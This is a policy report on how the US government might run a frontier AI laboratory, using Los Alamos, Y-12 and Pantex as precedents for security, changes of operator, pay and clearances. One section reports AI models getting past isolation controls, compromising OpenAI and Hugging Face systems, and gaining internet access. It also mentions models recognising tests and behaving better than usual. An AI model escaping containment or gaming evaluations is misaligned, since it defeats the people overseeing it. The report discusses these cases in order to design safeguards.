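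Companies often publish their security measures without saying which attackers those measures would stop. OpenAI (2025), for example, lists strict access controls, simulated attacks and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. These measures are sensible, but access controls at Los Alamos did not stop Lee from copying the weapons codes.

Gekker and colleagues conclude that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle. They want governments to share secret intelligence about attackers, help vet staff, and pay for protection that a company could not justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and governments and could profit from some of their recommendations. But companies do depend on government intelligence, since they cannot legally collect most of it themselves.

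A classified site would add armed guards, vaults, networks with no connection to the internet, and staff who have passed government background checks. Those staff could also act more easily on secret warnings about a particular spy or hacking method. The guards would be cheap by AI standards. Adjusted for inflation, Y-12's security budget would be about 2 percent of the $11 billion a year that building a one-gigawatt campus might cost.

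The bigger drawback would be slower work. Programmers could not freely download software or use outside computers, and someone would have to inspect every file that entered or left. Clearances would delay hiring and exclude some researchers. A laboratory could limit these problems by doing its early experiments outside the secure area and moving inside only for the large training runs that produce weights worth stealing. It would need to decide in advance what would make an experiment important enough to move.

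### When the model tries to get out

Unlike uranium, an AI model might exploit gaps in the security around it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models with some safeguards reduced. The models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

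On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors found that a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

In November OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, monitors everything its frontier research models do, and has teams of models try to break out. Whenever a model gets online, OpenAI's monitoring software halts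 the job by itself and warns the security team. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

The rule that OpenAI's frontier research models stop if its halting system stops working would have helped at Y-12. The camera there was broken for about six months while the plant kept running, and managers had little reason to hurry. When a fault stops valuable work, people want to repair it quickly, but they may also be tempted to switch the safeguard off. The staff who need the model should therefore not be able to switch it off.

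The 35-second limit is less reassuring, because a program can send a lot of data in that time and stopping it afterwards does not bring the data back. Physical isolation would therefore still matter. A classified network with no outside connection would make it harder for hackers to get in and for a model to get out, but employees would still need to move software and results across the gap. A model could also do damage inside the laboratory without reaching the internet, for instance by altering research data.

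OpenAI's pause was much shorter than the one at Los Alamos and had less outside supervision. NNSA officials took part in all the key decisions about restarting Los Alamos, while OpenAI decided for itself when its models were safe enough to continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing this kind of training, but admitted that a complete, evidence-based safety argument of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration.

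A government AI laboratory would need a restart plan before anything went wrong. Seven idle months at a one-gigawatt campus would waste about $6 billion at the Paducah project's price. Los Alamos sorted its activities by risk in the first days of its shutdown. An AI laboratory could sort its activities in advance, so that harmless work continued while investigators examined the dangerous model.

Testing the containment would be harder than testing guards. When a test leaked at Y-12, officials could rewrite it, but a capable model may recognise a test it has never seen and behave better than usual. The laboratory would also need to check records of the model's ordinary work, and give that job to people who would not lose money or status if they found a problem.

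## Replacing an operator: what competition for contracts achieved

After the security failures at Los Alamos and Y-12, both sites got new operators. The government usually replaces an operator through recompetition, in which the sponsor opens the existing contract to rival bidders.

### How a site changes hands

As a contract nears its end, the sponsor decides whether to extend it or invite bids. The Energy Department used to extend nearly all such contracts. Gallo explains that from fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress required a competition for each of the department's FFRDC contracts unless the energy secretary justified an exception. The department now decides case by case. It generally seeks bids when the operator has performed badly, when another operator might do the job better or more cheaply, or when the laboratory's mission is changing.

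The sponsor usually publishes draft terms for comment and then a formal request for proposals. Several firms or universities often form a new company to bid, and bidders name the senior managers they would install. A board of officials evaluates the bids and a more senior official picks the winner. Losing bidders can protest to GAO, and a protest may delay the handover by months.

The winner then typically spends about four months preparing to take over from the outgoing operator. Nearly all of the site's employees stay. When NNSA (2024) chose a new operator for the Pantex weapons plant, it required the company to offer a job to every current employee the company needed, except a few top managers. Employees who stayed in the same position would keep the same pay, and the new operator would take over the existing benefit plans.

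### Los Alamos after 2003

On 30 April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the University of California would have to compete for the Los Alamos contract for the first time. He blamed "systemic management failures" at the university after months of allegations about theft, fraud and security lapses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. An evaluation board of career civil servants started work in May 2004 and later spent five months on the bids, as Nextgov's *UC/Bechtel to manage Los Alamos* (2005) reports. The new operator took over in June 2006, more than three years after Abraham's announcement.

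NNSA raised the fee to attract industrial companies. The University of California had been earning about $8 million a year, and the final terms offered between $59 million and $79 million, according to Government Executive's *Energy boosts contractor share at Los Alamos* (2005). Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit company owned by the university and the industrial firms Bechtel, BWXT and URS, won the contract over a team led by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. The University of California, which Abraham had criticised, therefore kept a share of the contract.

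The Los Alamos contract ran for seven years, and the operator could earn up to 13 more through good performance. The Energy Department had been testing this kind of reward at Sandia. In 2005 GAO advised the department to evaluate that trial before using the reward elsewhere, but the department used it at Los Alamos without waiting for an evaluation, according to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019).

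In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico because of how the laboratory had packed it. The repository, which took waste from several Energy Department sites, closed for nearly three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars. NNSA cut the operator's fee for the year to $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015).

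The operator lost $57 million, which was 90 percent of its possible fee but only 2.5 percent of the annual value of the next Los Alamos contract. NNSA valued that contract at $11.3 billion over five years, or about $2.3 billion a year. Divided equally among the operator's four owners, the loss would have been about $14 million each. The accident cost much more, and the government bore most of that cost.

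Losing the contract was a bigger penalty. Los Alamos National Security could have stayed until 2026, but it missed its safety targets from fiscal 2012 to 2015 and had to leave in 2018. Eight more years would have been worth about $500 million in fees at the 2014 maximum. The prospect of losing that money did not prevent the failures. The laboratory suspended operations at one of its nuclear facilities from June 2013, eight months before the drum burst, until September 2016 while it corrected safety problems.

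Four teams bid in 2018, and none of the losers protested. Triad National Security won. It is a nonprofit company whose members are Battelle (a research organisation that manages several national laboratories), the Texas A&M University System and, again, the University of California. A University of California executive said that removing the profit motive was key to keeping the university involved, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*.

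| Operator of Los Alamos | Years | Fee | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943–2006 | About $8 million a year near the end | Repeated extensions without competition |
| Los Alamos National Security | 2006–2018 | Up to $63.4 million in 2014 | 7 years, plus up to 13 for good performance |
| Triad National Security | Since 2018 | Lower, saving an expected $76 million over ten years | 5 years, plus five one-year options |

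The 2018 competition cost about $14.8 million, including the handover, and the expected saving was five times that amount. The saving came from a lower fee and averages $7.6 million a year, a small part of the more than $50 million a year that the previous competition added to the maximum fee in 2005.

NNSA wanted shorter contracts so that it could review the operator's performance each year before extending the contract. In December 2022, it exercised all five of Triad's one-year options at once (NNSA, 2022). This gave the laboratory stability until October 2028 but removed the yearly decision that was supposed to keep the operator alert.

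### Y-12 and Pantex

NNSA began considering combined contracts in about 2007, mainly to save money. It asked for bids on a combined contract for Y-12 and Pantex in December 2011, seven months before the activists cut the fences, so the contract was not a response to the 2012 break-in. NNSA received three bids and in January 2013 chose Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), a company led by Bechtel. Losing bidders protested three times, and CNS did not start until July 2014, more than six years after planning for the competition began.

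CNS promised to save $3.27 billion over ten years. GAO explains that this figure counted each saving again in every later year of the contract. If CNS cut annual costs by $327 million in the first year and kept them down, it would reach the total without further savings. Officials at some sites doubted that CNS could cut as many jobs as the plan assumed, because each plant would need its own guards whoever managed it.

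The savings target fell to $2.9 billion in 2017, mainly because NNSA had dropped an option to add work at Savannah River. By September 2018 NNSA had verified $515 million of savings, about 80 percent of what CNS had planned to save by then, and GAO judged the figure reasonable. Most of the savings came from reducing staff. The contract's estimated value was $22 billion over ten years, and at that rate CNS had saved about 5 percent, although it kept a share of the savings.

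The contract may have rewarded cost-cutting too much. In some years CNS could earn more for cutting costs than for doing its main job well. It also had to achieve at least 80 percent of its planned savings to keep the contract beyond the first five years. In September 2017, when it was unclear whether CNS would reach that threshold, NNSA removed this absolute requirement. Officials said that savings had never been as important to them as the weapons work. CNS eventually achieved 87 percent of its planned savings.

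In 2020 NNSA decided to replace CNS, citing failings in cyber security and in criticality safety (preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions). The savings target may not have caused these failings, but savings were clearly not enough to make CNS a satisfactory operator. NNSA declined the contract's last three option years and expected CNS to leave by the end of September 2021.

The replacement went badly. NNSA chose a team of Fluor and an Amentum company in November 2021, but rivals protested. In May 2022 NNSA cancelled both the award and the competition. It decided to give each site its own contract, although combining the sites had been the main way to save money a decade earlier. Jill Hruby, who led NNSA, said separate contracts would give each site the management attention its "significantly different work" needed, according to Washington Technology's *Back to square one for $28B nuclear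 management contract* (2022).

NNSA kept extending CNS's contract because the plants still needed an operator. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 20* suggested that CNS might end up better off than if NNSA had let it finish its original term. That seems right for Y-12. A new company took over Pantex in November 2024, but the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists CNS's Y-12 contract as ending in September 2027. If CNS stays until then, it will have run the plant three years longer than its original contract allowed, and seven years after NNSA decided to remove it.

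### Did competition improve the laboratories?

The clearest gain was in cost at Y-12 and Pantex, but merging the two sites probably produced some of it, and the government has now separated them. At Los Alamos the first competition made the laboratory more expensive. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) examined the change of operator there and the similar one at Livermore in 2007. Fees rose, the new operator at Los Alamos had to pay a New Mexico tax from which the university had been exempt, and the government had to add $30 million to the pension fund at each laboratory. The committee estimated the burden on the laboratories' budgets at around $100 million a year. Some of this was not a real loss to taxpayers, because at Livermore the government saved on contributions to the university's pension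 system.

The results for safety and security were disappointing. Los Alamos had further security incidents after 2006 as well as the waste accident, and NNSA lost confidence in CNS, the operator it had chosen. NNSA officials told GAO that a better safety culture was a main reason for the 2018 competition, yet NNSA did not mention safety culture in its report to Congress on the competition's benefits. The new contract sensibly requires Triad to work on safety culture, but NNSA could have tried to negotiate that requirement with the existing operator.

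The new contracts seem to have had little effect on the science. Employees feared that managers would put earning the larger fee ahead of research, but the National Research Council committee repeatedly asked for examples and received none. A senior scientist at Los Alamos told the committee that about 4 percent of staff left each year. Many of the worst problems, such as the time researchers spent getting approval for small purchases, were just as common at Sandia, which had kept the same operator since 1993. This is good evidence that the new contracts did not cause those problems. It also suggests that a new operator could not fix them, since many came from the laboratories' relationship with NNSA.

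Replacing the operator hurt morale. Staff at Los Alamos and Livermore had been employees of a public university, and their status, pensions and health benefits changed abruptly. NNSA seems to have learned from this, judging by the protection it gave workers at Pantex in 2024.

By 2009, the Energy Department was unenthusiastic about competition. In a policy statement that Gallo quotes, it said that most new operators had not performed better than the old ones, and that any improvements might have happened without competition. It estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million.

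A commission that studied the department's laboratories in 2003 argued that competition "imposes discipline" in a way that oversight alone cannot. If so, part of the benefit is that operators work harder because they might be replaced, and comparing old operators with new ones would not measure it. A sponsor that never looks at alternatives also can't know whether another operator would do better. NASA's inspector general made this criticism in 2009, after the agency renewed the contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory without assessing possible competitors.

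But the threat of replacement works only if the operator believes it. The University of California lost sole control of Los Alamos in 2006, but it was part of the winning team both then and in 2018. CNS continued as operator even after losing its contract. A company could reasonably conclude from these cases that it might keep its role after performing poorly, either by finding new partners or by waiting.

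By contrast, Battelle still runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, under its 1964 contract. The laboratory received about $1.6 billion in federal research money in fiscal 2024, so keeping the same operator has not kept it small. It is weak evidence on whether competition is necessary, though, because it does not build or assemble nuclear weapons, and nobody knows what another operator would have done there. The contract comes up for renewal every few years, so the department could look for alternatives without always holding a full competition.

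NNSA has itself moved back towards longer relationships. The Pantex contract could last 20 years. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* explains that six of the agency's eight operating contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, and that companies could not find enough good senior managers to bid for so many at once. The agency now plans to hold one competition every two years, though even this is proving difficult. It had intended to award the Savannah River contract in 2026, but in August it was still evaluating bids and extended the existing operator's term to September 2027 (NNSA, 2026).

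### Two British operators that the state replaced

Britain has twice ended private operation without hiring another company. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds British nuclear warheads, had been under private management since 1993, most recently by a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. The Ministry of Defence took over the operating company in the summer of 2021, four years before the contract was due to end, because it wanted a simpler relationship and more freedom to change the work as the warhead programme grew. Most employees kept working for the same company.

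Serco began managing the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, in 1995. In 2012 the government announced that it would not extend the contract because it wanted closer ties with universities. At the start of 2015 the government took over the laboratory's operating company, with the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners.

Both cases show that a sponsor can remove a contractor without finding a rival to replace it, as long as the operating company and its staff can transfer to the state intact. Neither case proves that civil servants manage laboratories better. An American agency would find such a transfer harder, because it would have to fit thousands of people into federal pay scales or create a government corporation to employ them.

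### Changing the operator of an AI laboratory

A competition to run a frontier AI laboratory might attract very few bidders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models, and only a few other American companies, such as Meta, have trained very large ones. Some would refuse the work, and any that accepted would have conflicts of interest. Few organisations know how to run a government laboratory, and Battelle runs or helps run seven of the Energy Department's 16 FFRDCs. The most likely bidders would be teams that combined an AI company with Battelle or a university, and there might be two or three. More organisations, including MITRE and RAND, could bid to run a laboratory that only tested models.

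AI companies would also worry about what their bids revealed. After the failed competition for Y-12 and Pantex, Washington Technology pointed out that the teams knew much more about each other's plans from the protests and official explanations of the result. A construction company could tolerate that, but an AI company that had described its training methods might have given away its most valuable secrets and still lost the contract. The sponsor could avoid this by judging bidders on their managers, past work and a practical test, without asking for methods in writing.

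A laboratory could probably change operators during a major training run, because the chips and most of the engineers would stay in place. Training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so the engineers could pause the run and resume it from there. Stopping all work for a four-month handover would waste about $3.6 billion, at the $30 million a day calculated earlier for a one-gigawatt campus.

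The greater danger is that nobody would be clearly in charge. The outgoing managers would have little to gain from investigating a strange result, and the new ones might not recognise it as strange. The contract should therefore keep the old operator fully responsible until a fixed date and give the new managers access to the records and test results well before then. Neither operator should start a large run in the last few weeks before that date. If a run has to continue through the change, both teams should test the same checkpoint and record any disagreement before control passes.

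The new operator would also need everything required to continue the run. DuPont's patent clause solved this problem at Hanford, but an AI operator might bring its own training code and take it away when it left. The government would then own the chips and a half-trained model that its staff could not finish. The original contract would have to give the laboratory a permanent right to use all such code and to let a later operator change it.

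Competition would still be much too slow for an urgent problem. More than three years passed between Abraham's announcement and the handover at Los Alamos, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time. A sponsor that lost confidence in an AI laboratory's managers would need to act within days. It should have the right to remove the director and other named managers without ending the contract, and know in advance which of its own officials or senior laboratory staff could take over until the operator found acceptable replacements.

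## Hiring and paying AI researchers

Almost all of a laboratory's employees stay when the operator changes, so a new contract does little to improve a weak research staff. A new AI laboratory would start without a staff and have to compete with AI companies for researchers. An operator could recruit them more easily than a government agency could, because it is free of civil service rules on hiring and salaries. But the government, which reimburses the operator's costs, will cover only part of a very high salary.

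### The limit on reimbursable pay

Congress set the present limit in 2013 at $487,000 a year per employee and linked it to the growth of American pay. It reached $671,000 in 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, used the same formula to calculate a limit of $695,000 for 2026.

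The limit applies to the total of salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some benefits. It covers every employee on federal contracts awarded since June 2014, including Triad's contract for Los Alamos. Auditors can also reject a salary below the limit if it is unreasonable for the job. Federal cost rules have long excluded pay tied to changes in a company's share price, so an AI company running a laboratory could not bill the government for the rising value of its employees' stock.

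An operator may pay more than the limit if it covers the difference itself. ProPublica's *The Mitre Corporation*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists eleven executives who earned more than the 2024 limit of $646,000. The chief technology officer, for example, earned $1.04 million. A technical fellow earned $516,609, well below the limit.

An agency head can also make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the agency would otherwise lose. The energy secretary could therefore approve much higher pay for a group of AI researchers without a new law. The White House budget director must report these exceptions to Congress, so the secretary would probably have to defend them in public.

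### What laboratories and companies pay

Most laboratory scientists earn far less than the maximum salary the government would reimburse. Los Alamos National Laboratory's job advertisement *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)* offers $150,300 to $260,800. Applicants must be recognised experts, normally with a master's degree and 12 years of experience. The laboratory's *Research Engineer (Scientist 1/2)* advertisement offers $96,600 to $176,000 for early-career work on AI.

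These jobs pay well by the standards of the laboratories. In fiscal 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory paid its 16,487 employees an average of about $124,000. The average at Sandia was $145,000, according to Sandia Lab News. MITRE spent an average of about $185,000 on salary and benefits for each person it employed during 2024, including those who worked only part of the year, based on its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

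Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $1.3 million a year. That average includes lawyers and salespeople, so its leading researchers probably cost more. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so what employees receive will depend on when they can sell and at what price.

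Anthropic now spends about seven times as much per employee on pay and benefits as Sandia does. That gap is much wider than the one between DuPont's engineers and government technicians during the Second World War.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025, so that would be about $390,000 for a new PhD and nearly $1 million or more for a senior researcher. The reimbursement limit for contractors falls between these two amounts, so a contractor-run laboratory could match the companies' offers to new PhDs without special permission, but not their offers to senior researchers.

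Los Alamos offers even its senior AI scientists less than $390,000, so the federal limit is not keeping its salaries down. Its budget and existing pay scale are more likely reasons. If the laboratory paid AI researchers several times as much as its weapons physicists, the physicists would want raises too. Doubling everyone's pay at Los Alamos would cost another $2 billion a year. A new laboratory with its own pay scale would avoid some of these problems.

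### What 500 researchers would cost

Suppose a government laboratory with a one-gigawatt campus employed 500 researchers. The campus would cost about $11 billion a year over five years, at the Paducah project's price.

| Pay for each researcher | Annual cost of 500 | Compared with the campus |
|---|---|---|
| $260,800, the top of the Los Alamos scale for senior AI scientists | $130 million | 1.2% |
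| $695,000, the 2026 limit on reimbursement | $348 million | 3.2% |
| $1.28 million, Anthropic's average for all staff | $642 million | 5.8% |

Benefits would add perhaps a quarter to the first figure, judging by Sandia's labour costs. Even so, raising everyone's pay from the Los Alamos scale to Anthropic's average would cost only about as much as the campus does in 17 days. It would make little sense to build such a campus and then save on salaries by hiring people who could not use it well.

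The AI companies' spending supports this. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Thirteen days of that spending would pay the 500 researchers for a year at the company's average pay. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the third quarter, so staff accounted for about a tenth of the total.

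A nonprofit operator could not itself pay the difference between the reimbursement limit and what AI companies pay. MITRE's entire 2024 surplus, about $75 million, would raise fewer than 130 people from the limit to Anthropic's average pay. The sponsor would have to grant an exception to the limit and provide the money.

High pay would take up a much larger share of the budget at a laboratory that only tested models, because it would need far less computing. The Federation of American Scientists compares the larger version of its proposed laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person, which has to cover offices and computers as well as pay. At Anthropic's average pay, the same budget would cover about 100 people and leave nothing for computing. A testing laboratory the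 size of the Institute would need a bigger budget or researchers willing to take a large pay cut.

Congress might object to the salaries even if they made financial sense. It complained about pay at the Aerospace Corporation in the early 1960s, when the sums were far smaller. The sponsor's experts, on federal salaries, would also supervise people paid six times as much, and some of these experts would presumably apply for jobs at the laboratory.

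### Why some people would accept less

The Federation of American Scientists argues that many senior researchers at companies feel constrained by commercial secrecy and have little chance to do fundamental work they can publish. It says many have looked for university jobs despite much lower pay, but gives no figures. As at Los Alamos, a government lab would appeal less to these researchers as more of its work became secret.

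Access to large computers would attract professors more than company researchers. Los Alamos tells applicants that they will use some of the world's most advanced supercomputers, which few universities could match. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. Someone who left Anthropic for a national laboratory would probably have less computing power for training large models.

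A government laboratory can offer researchers unique secret problems. The senior post at Los Alamos is in the Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence group, which builds AI tools for weapons physics and works with scarce or unreliable experimental data. Some researchers would find this work fascinating or feel a duty to help. Others would refuse to work on nuclear weapons at any salary, so an AI laboratory might recruit more widely if it were separate from the weapons programme.

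Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows that some prominent people will move from AI companies to public service. Jade Leung joined the institute from OpenAI in 2023 and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind in 2024 and became chief scientist. Both were still at the institute in 2025. They may not be typical, though, because they had unusual influence over a new institution, while a junior researcher would take a similar pay cut for a less interesting job.

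People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Kelly was a policy official rather than a researcher, but a public laboratory should expect AI companies to recruit its scientists once those scientists have learned how the government tests models.

High pay does not guarantee that researchers will stay at a company either. Kabir mentions one who left Meta after a year, despite reportedly being recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion. Stock market listings could also help public laboratories, because people who have already made several million dollars can afford to take an interesting job at a lower salary. They would be easiest to recruit after they have received and sold most of their shares.

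### Clearances and citizenship

Both Los Alamos posts require a Q clearance, the Energy Department's permission to see its most sensitive nuclear secrets. Only US citizens can get one, except in extremely rare cases, and dual citizens may not receive the further permissions some jobs need. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who lack permanent US residence cannot enter the laboratory's facilities.

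These rules would prevent a laboratory that required clearances for every job from hiring many of the researchers AI companies employ. Among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, about 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, according to MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these researchers may since have become US citizens.

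The wartime programme was more flexible about citizenship. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he directed the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, and he became an American only in 1944. Under the present Los Alamos rules he would have needed a rare exception. Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany and spied for the Soviet Union, shows the danger of this flexibility, but two other spies in the programme, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in the United States.

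A full background investigation can take most of a year, while a company can put a new researcher to work within weeks. A good candidate may accept another offer during the wait. The laboratory could hire people for unclassified work immediately and move them to classified projects once they are cleared. It would need enough worthwhile unclassified work to keep them busy and a separate place to do it.

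The sponsor could reduce the problem by requiring clearances only for work that needs them. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that much research on AI model security requires no classified information, though testing whether a model could leak particular secrets might. A researcher without a clearance could develop tests of a model's ability to write malicious software. A cleared colleague could then run them on a secret model and share whatever results the rules allowed.

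Los Alamos also tests new employees for drugs. It dismisses those who test positive for marijuana, even if they used it before receiving the job offer and even though New Mexico has legalised it. Some researchers from California would find it hard to take this rule seriously.

Location might matter more to people with families. The early-career post is on site in Los Alamos, a small town in the mountains of New Mexico, but the senior scientist can choose between there and Ann Arbor, Michigan. An AI laboratory could offer more locations, because researchers do not need to work near the chips. It could put its data center where electricity is available and open secure offices in San Francisco, Seattle or Boston. Each office would add another site and another connection to the central computers to secure.

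### Shares in AI companies

Researchers at a laboratory that trains its own models might, like testers, have to sell their shares in AI companies, because they could have a conflict of interest when advising on which company's software to buy or whether to share a new method with industry. Someone with no part in such decisions could perhaps keep a small holding, but a single rule for everyone with access to companies' secrets would be simpler.

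Selling shares can bring a large tax bill. Federal officials who must sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest can ask for a certificate that lets them postpone tax on the gain if they reinvest in approved assets, such as diversified funds. Employees of contractors do not qualify. A contractor's researcher who sold $5 million of shares that cost almost nothing could immediately owe around $1.2 million in federal tax, which a civil servant with a certificate could postpone. Congress could remove this difference by extending the certificates to staff at designated laboratories.

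Unvested shares may be a bigger obstacle, since at OpenAI's average they would be worth about $1.5 million a year. A laboratory that could not afford to replace them with cash might have to wait until they vested before hiring a researcher.

### Staff who would rather leave

Schneier and Sanders would let researchers leave rather than pay them more than civil servants. They doubt that the remaining private companies could still afford much higher salaries. If the whole industry collapsed, researchers might have few better offers. But Google and Meta could keep paying AI researchers from their advertising profits even if OpenAI and Anthropic failed.

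The opposing view is that the staff are the most valuable thing a government could acquire, and they can resign. Schneier and Sanders themselves partly support this view when they say the companies are valuable because their scientists and engineers keep producing new ideas. A government that took over the companies and then drove those people away with lower pay would lose much of what it wanted, in addition to the know-how lost in a forced takeover.

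The two positions suit different laboratories. A laboratory that ran existing models cheaply for the public could probably manage with capable engineers on modest pay. One trying to build the strongest model in the world would need some of the few hundred or few thousand people who know how to do it, and civil service salaries would be a poor way to attract them. A testing laboratory would fall in between, since it would need people who understand the newest models, but fewer of them than it would take to build one.

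AI may reduce the number of people any laboratory needs. Models now write most of the code at the leading companies, so a small team can run experiments that once took a large one. But laboratories still need people to decide which experiments are worth the computing time and to notice when a result is wrong, and Kabir's figures imply that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026.

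A government laboratory would benefit less from using AI models than AI companies would if its models were weaker than theirs. To use the best models on a classified network, it would need a company willing to provide copies of the weights. Its staff would also have to check code the models wrote carefully, particularly if a company's model had written the software for testing that company's products.

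If AI takes over more of the routine programming, the ideal staff may be small and very highly paid. A hundred exceptional researchers at $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than the cost of 500 people paid at the reimbursement limit. Under the ordinary rules, however, the government would reimburse the operator for all of the larger payroll but less than a quarter of the smaller one.

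## Whether AI companies could operate a government-owned laboratory

An AI company could staff a new laboratory faster than any other operator, because it already employs people who train frontier models together. The government chose DuPont for Hanford for much the same reason. But the laboratory's products would resemble the company's own. The company would also be contracting with a government that spent much of 2026 fighting one of the leading AI companies in court.

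### Companies, nonprofits and consortia

The telephone company AT&T ran Sandia for almost 44 years without a fee. In 1949 Sandia was the branch of Los Alamos that turned bomb designs into working weapons, and it needed an operator with industrial experience. President Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the job was a chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". According to Sandia Lab News, when officials visited Wilson two weeks later, he raised the government's antitrust suit against AT&T, the defence work the company already had and his preference for taking no profit or fee. A later article in Sandia Lab News (1974) concluded from documents of the time that the company was "not entirely enthusiastic".

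AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up a subsidiary called Sandia Corporation, which took over the laboratory on 1 November 1949. The 1,700 University of California employees who worked there moved to its payroll. The government reimbursed all expenses and gave the company unusual freedom to manage. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) reports that the no-profit, no-fee arrangement was still in force almost forty years later.

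An operator that takes no fee can still benefit in other ways. The antitrust suit sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but the Defense Department argued against a break-up, and the Justice Department settled in 1956 without one. An AI company that ran a laboratory without a fee might hope for similar help with a merger, an export licence or a power line.

Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1948 to 1984, as well as uranium enrichment plants nearby. Like AT&T, it brought experience with large-scale production. Neither company sold warheads or enriched uranium to anyone else, so work at the government sites could do little to help or harm their own products.

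A nonprofit such as Battelle knows how to run a government laboratory and has no AI model to sell, but it has never trained a frontier model. It would have to recruit people who had, or hire an AI company as a subcontractor, which would reintroduce the company's conflict of interest. Battelle also depends on the Energy Department for many of its contracts, so it might hesitate to tell officials that a project was a mistake.

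A consortium of AI companies would have more expertise than any one of them, and no single company would get all the benefit. But each would have reason to keep its best people and methods for itself. Fourteen American chipmakers faced this problem after 1987 in Sematech, a research consortium that got about half its money from the government. They were reluctant to share manufacturing secrets, so Sematech turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. An AI consortium would probably do better at shared problems, such as protecting model weights, than at building a model. Its members would also need protection from antitrust law, since they would be discussing future products.

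A nonprofit operator with researchers from AI companies in senior posts is probably the most workable choice for a laboratory that trains models. It would be slower to start than an AI company, but the government could replace one company's staff without replacing the whole management.

### When the operator sells a similar product

An AI company sells models to millions of customers, and a model from the laboratory might do many of the same jobs as the company's own models. DuPont, by contrast, could not have sold plutonium to anyone but the government.

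The conflict of interest would start with staffing. An AI company that lent its best researchers for two years might fall several models behind its rivals. DuPont also lost good engineers to Hanford, but its nylon business could tolerate the delay. The AI company would be tempted to lend people it could spare, and officials without technical experience might not notice. The company might also profit if the laboratory did badly, because the government would then have to buy more of the company's models.

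Ideas would be harder to keep separate than equipment. Someone who learned at the laboratory that a certain training method works would still know it after returning to the company, even without copying any files. The company's methods could also leak to government employees and perhaps to the next operator.

Patents would matter less than they did at Hanford. AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, since a patent has to describe the invention publicly. A clause that gave the government every patent could therefore leave it without many of those methods. The government would need the training code, the records of failed experiments and the right to let someone else use both.

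A company could benefit from the laboratory's model without copying its weights. It could collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. To prevent this, the contract would have to ban the company from copying the laboratory's outputs and training data as well as its weights.

The operator might also see its rivals' secrets if the laboratory licensed or tested their models. TRW could not persuade other missile manufacturers that its advisory subsidiary would keep their designs confidential, and an AI company would not persuade its rivals either. A laboratory run by one AI company could train models for the government, but it should not license or test other companies' models.

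### A sample term sheet

Suppose the Energy Department owned a laboratory that trained models for science and classified work, and wanted a single AI company to run it. The two sides might begin with terms like these.

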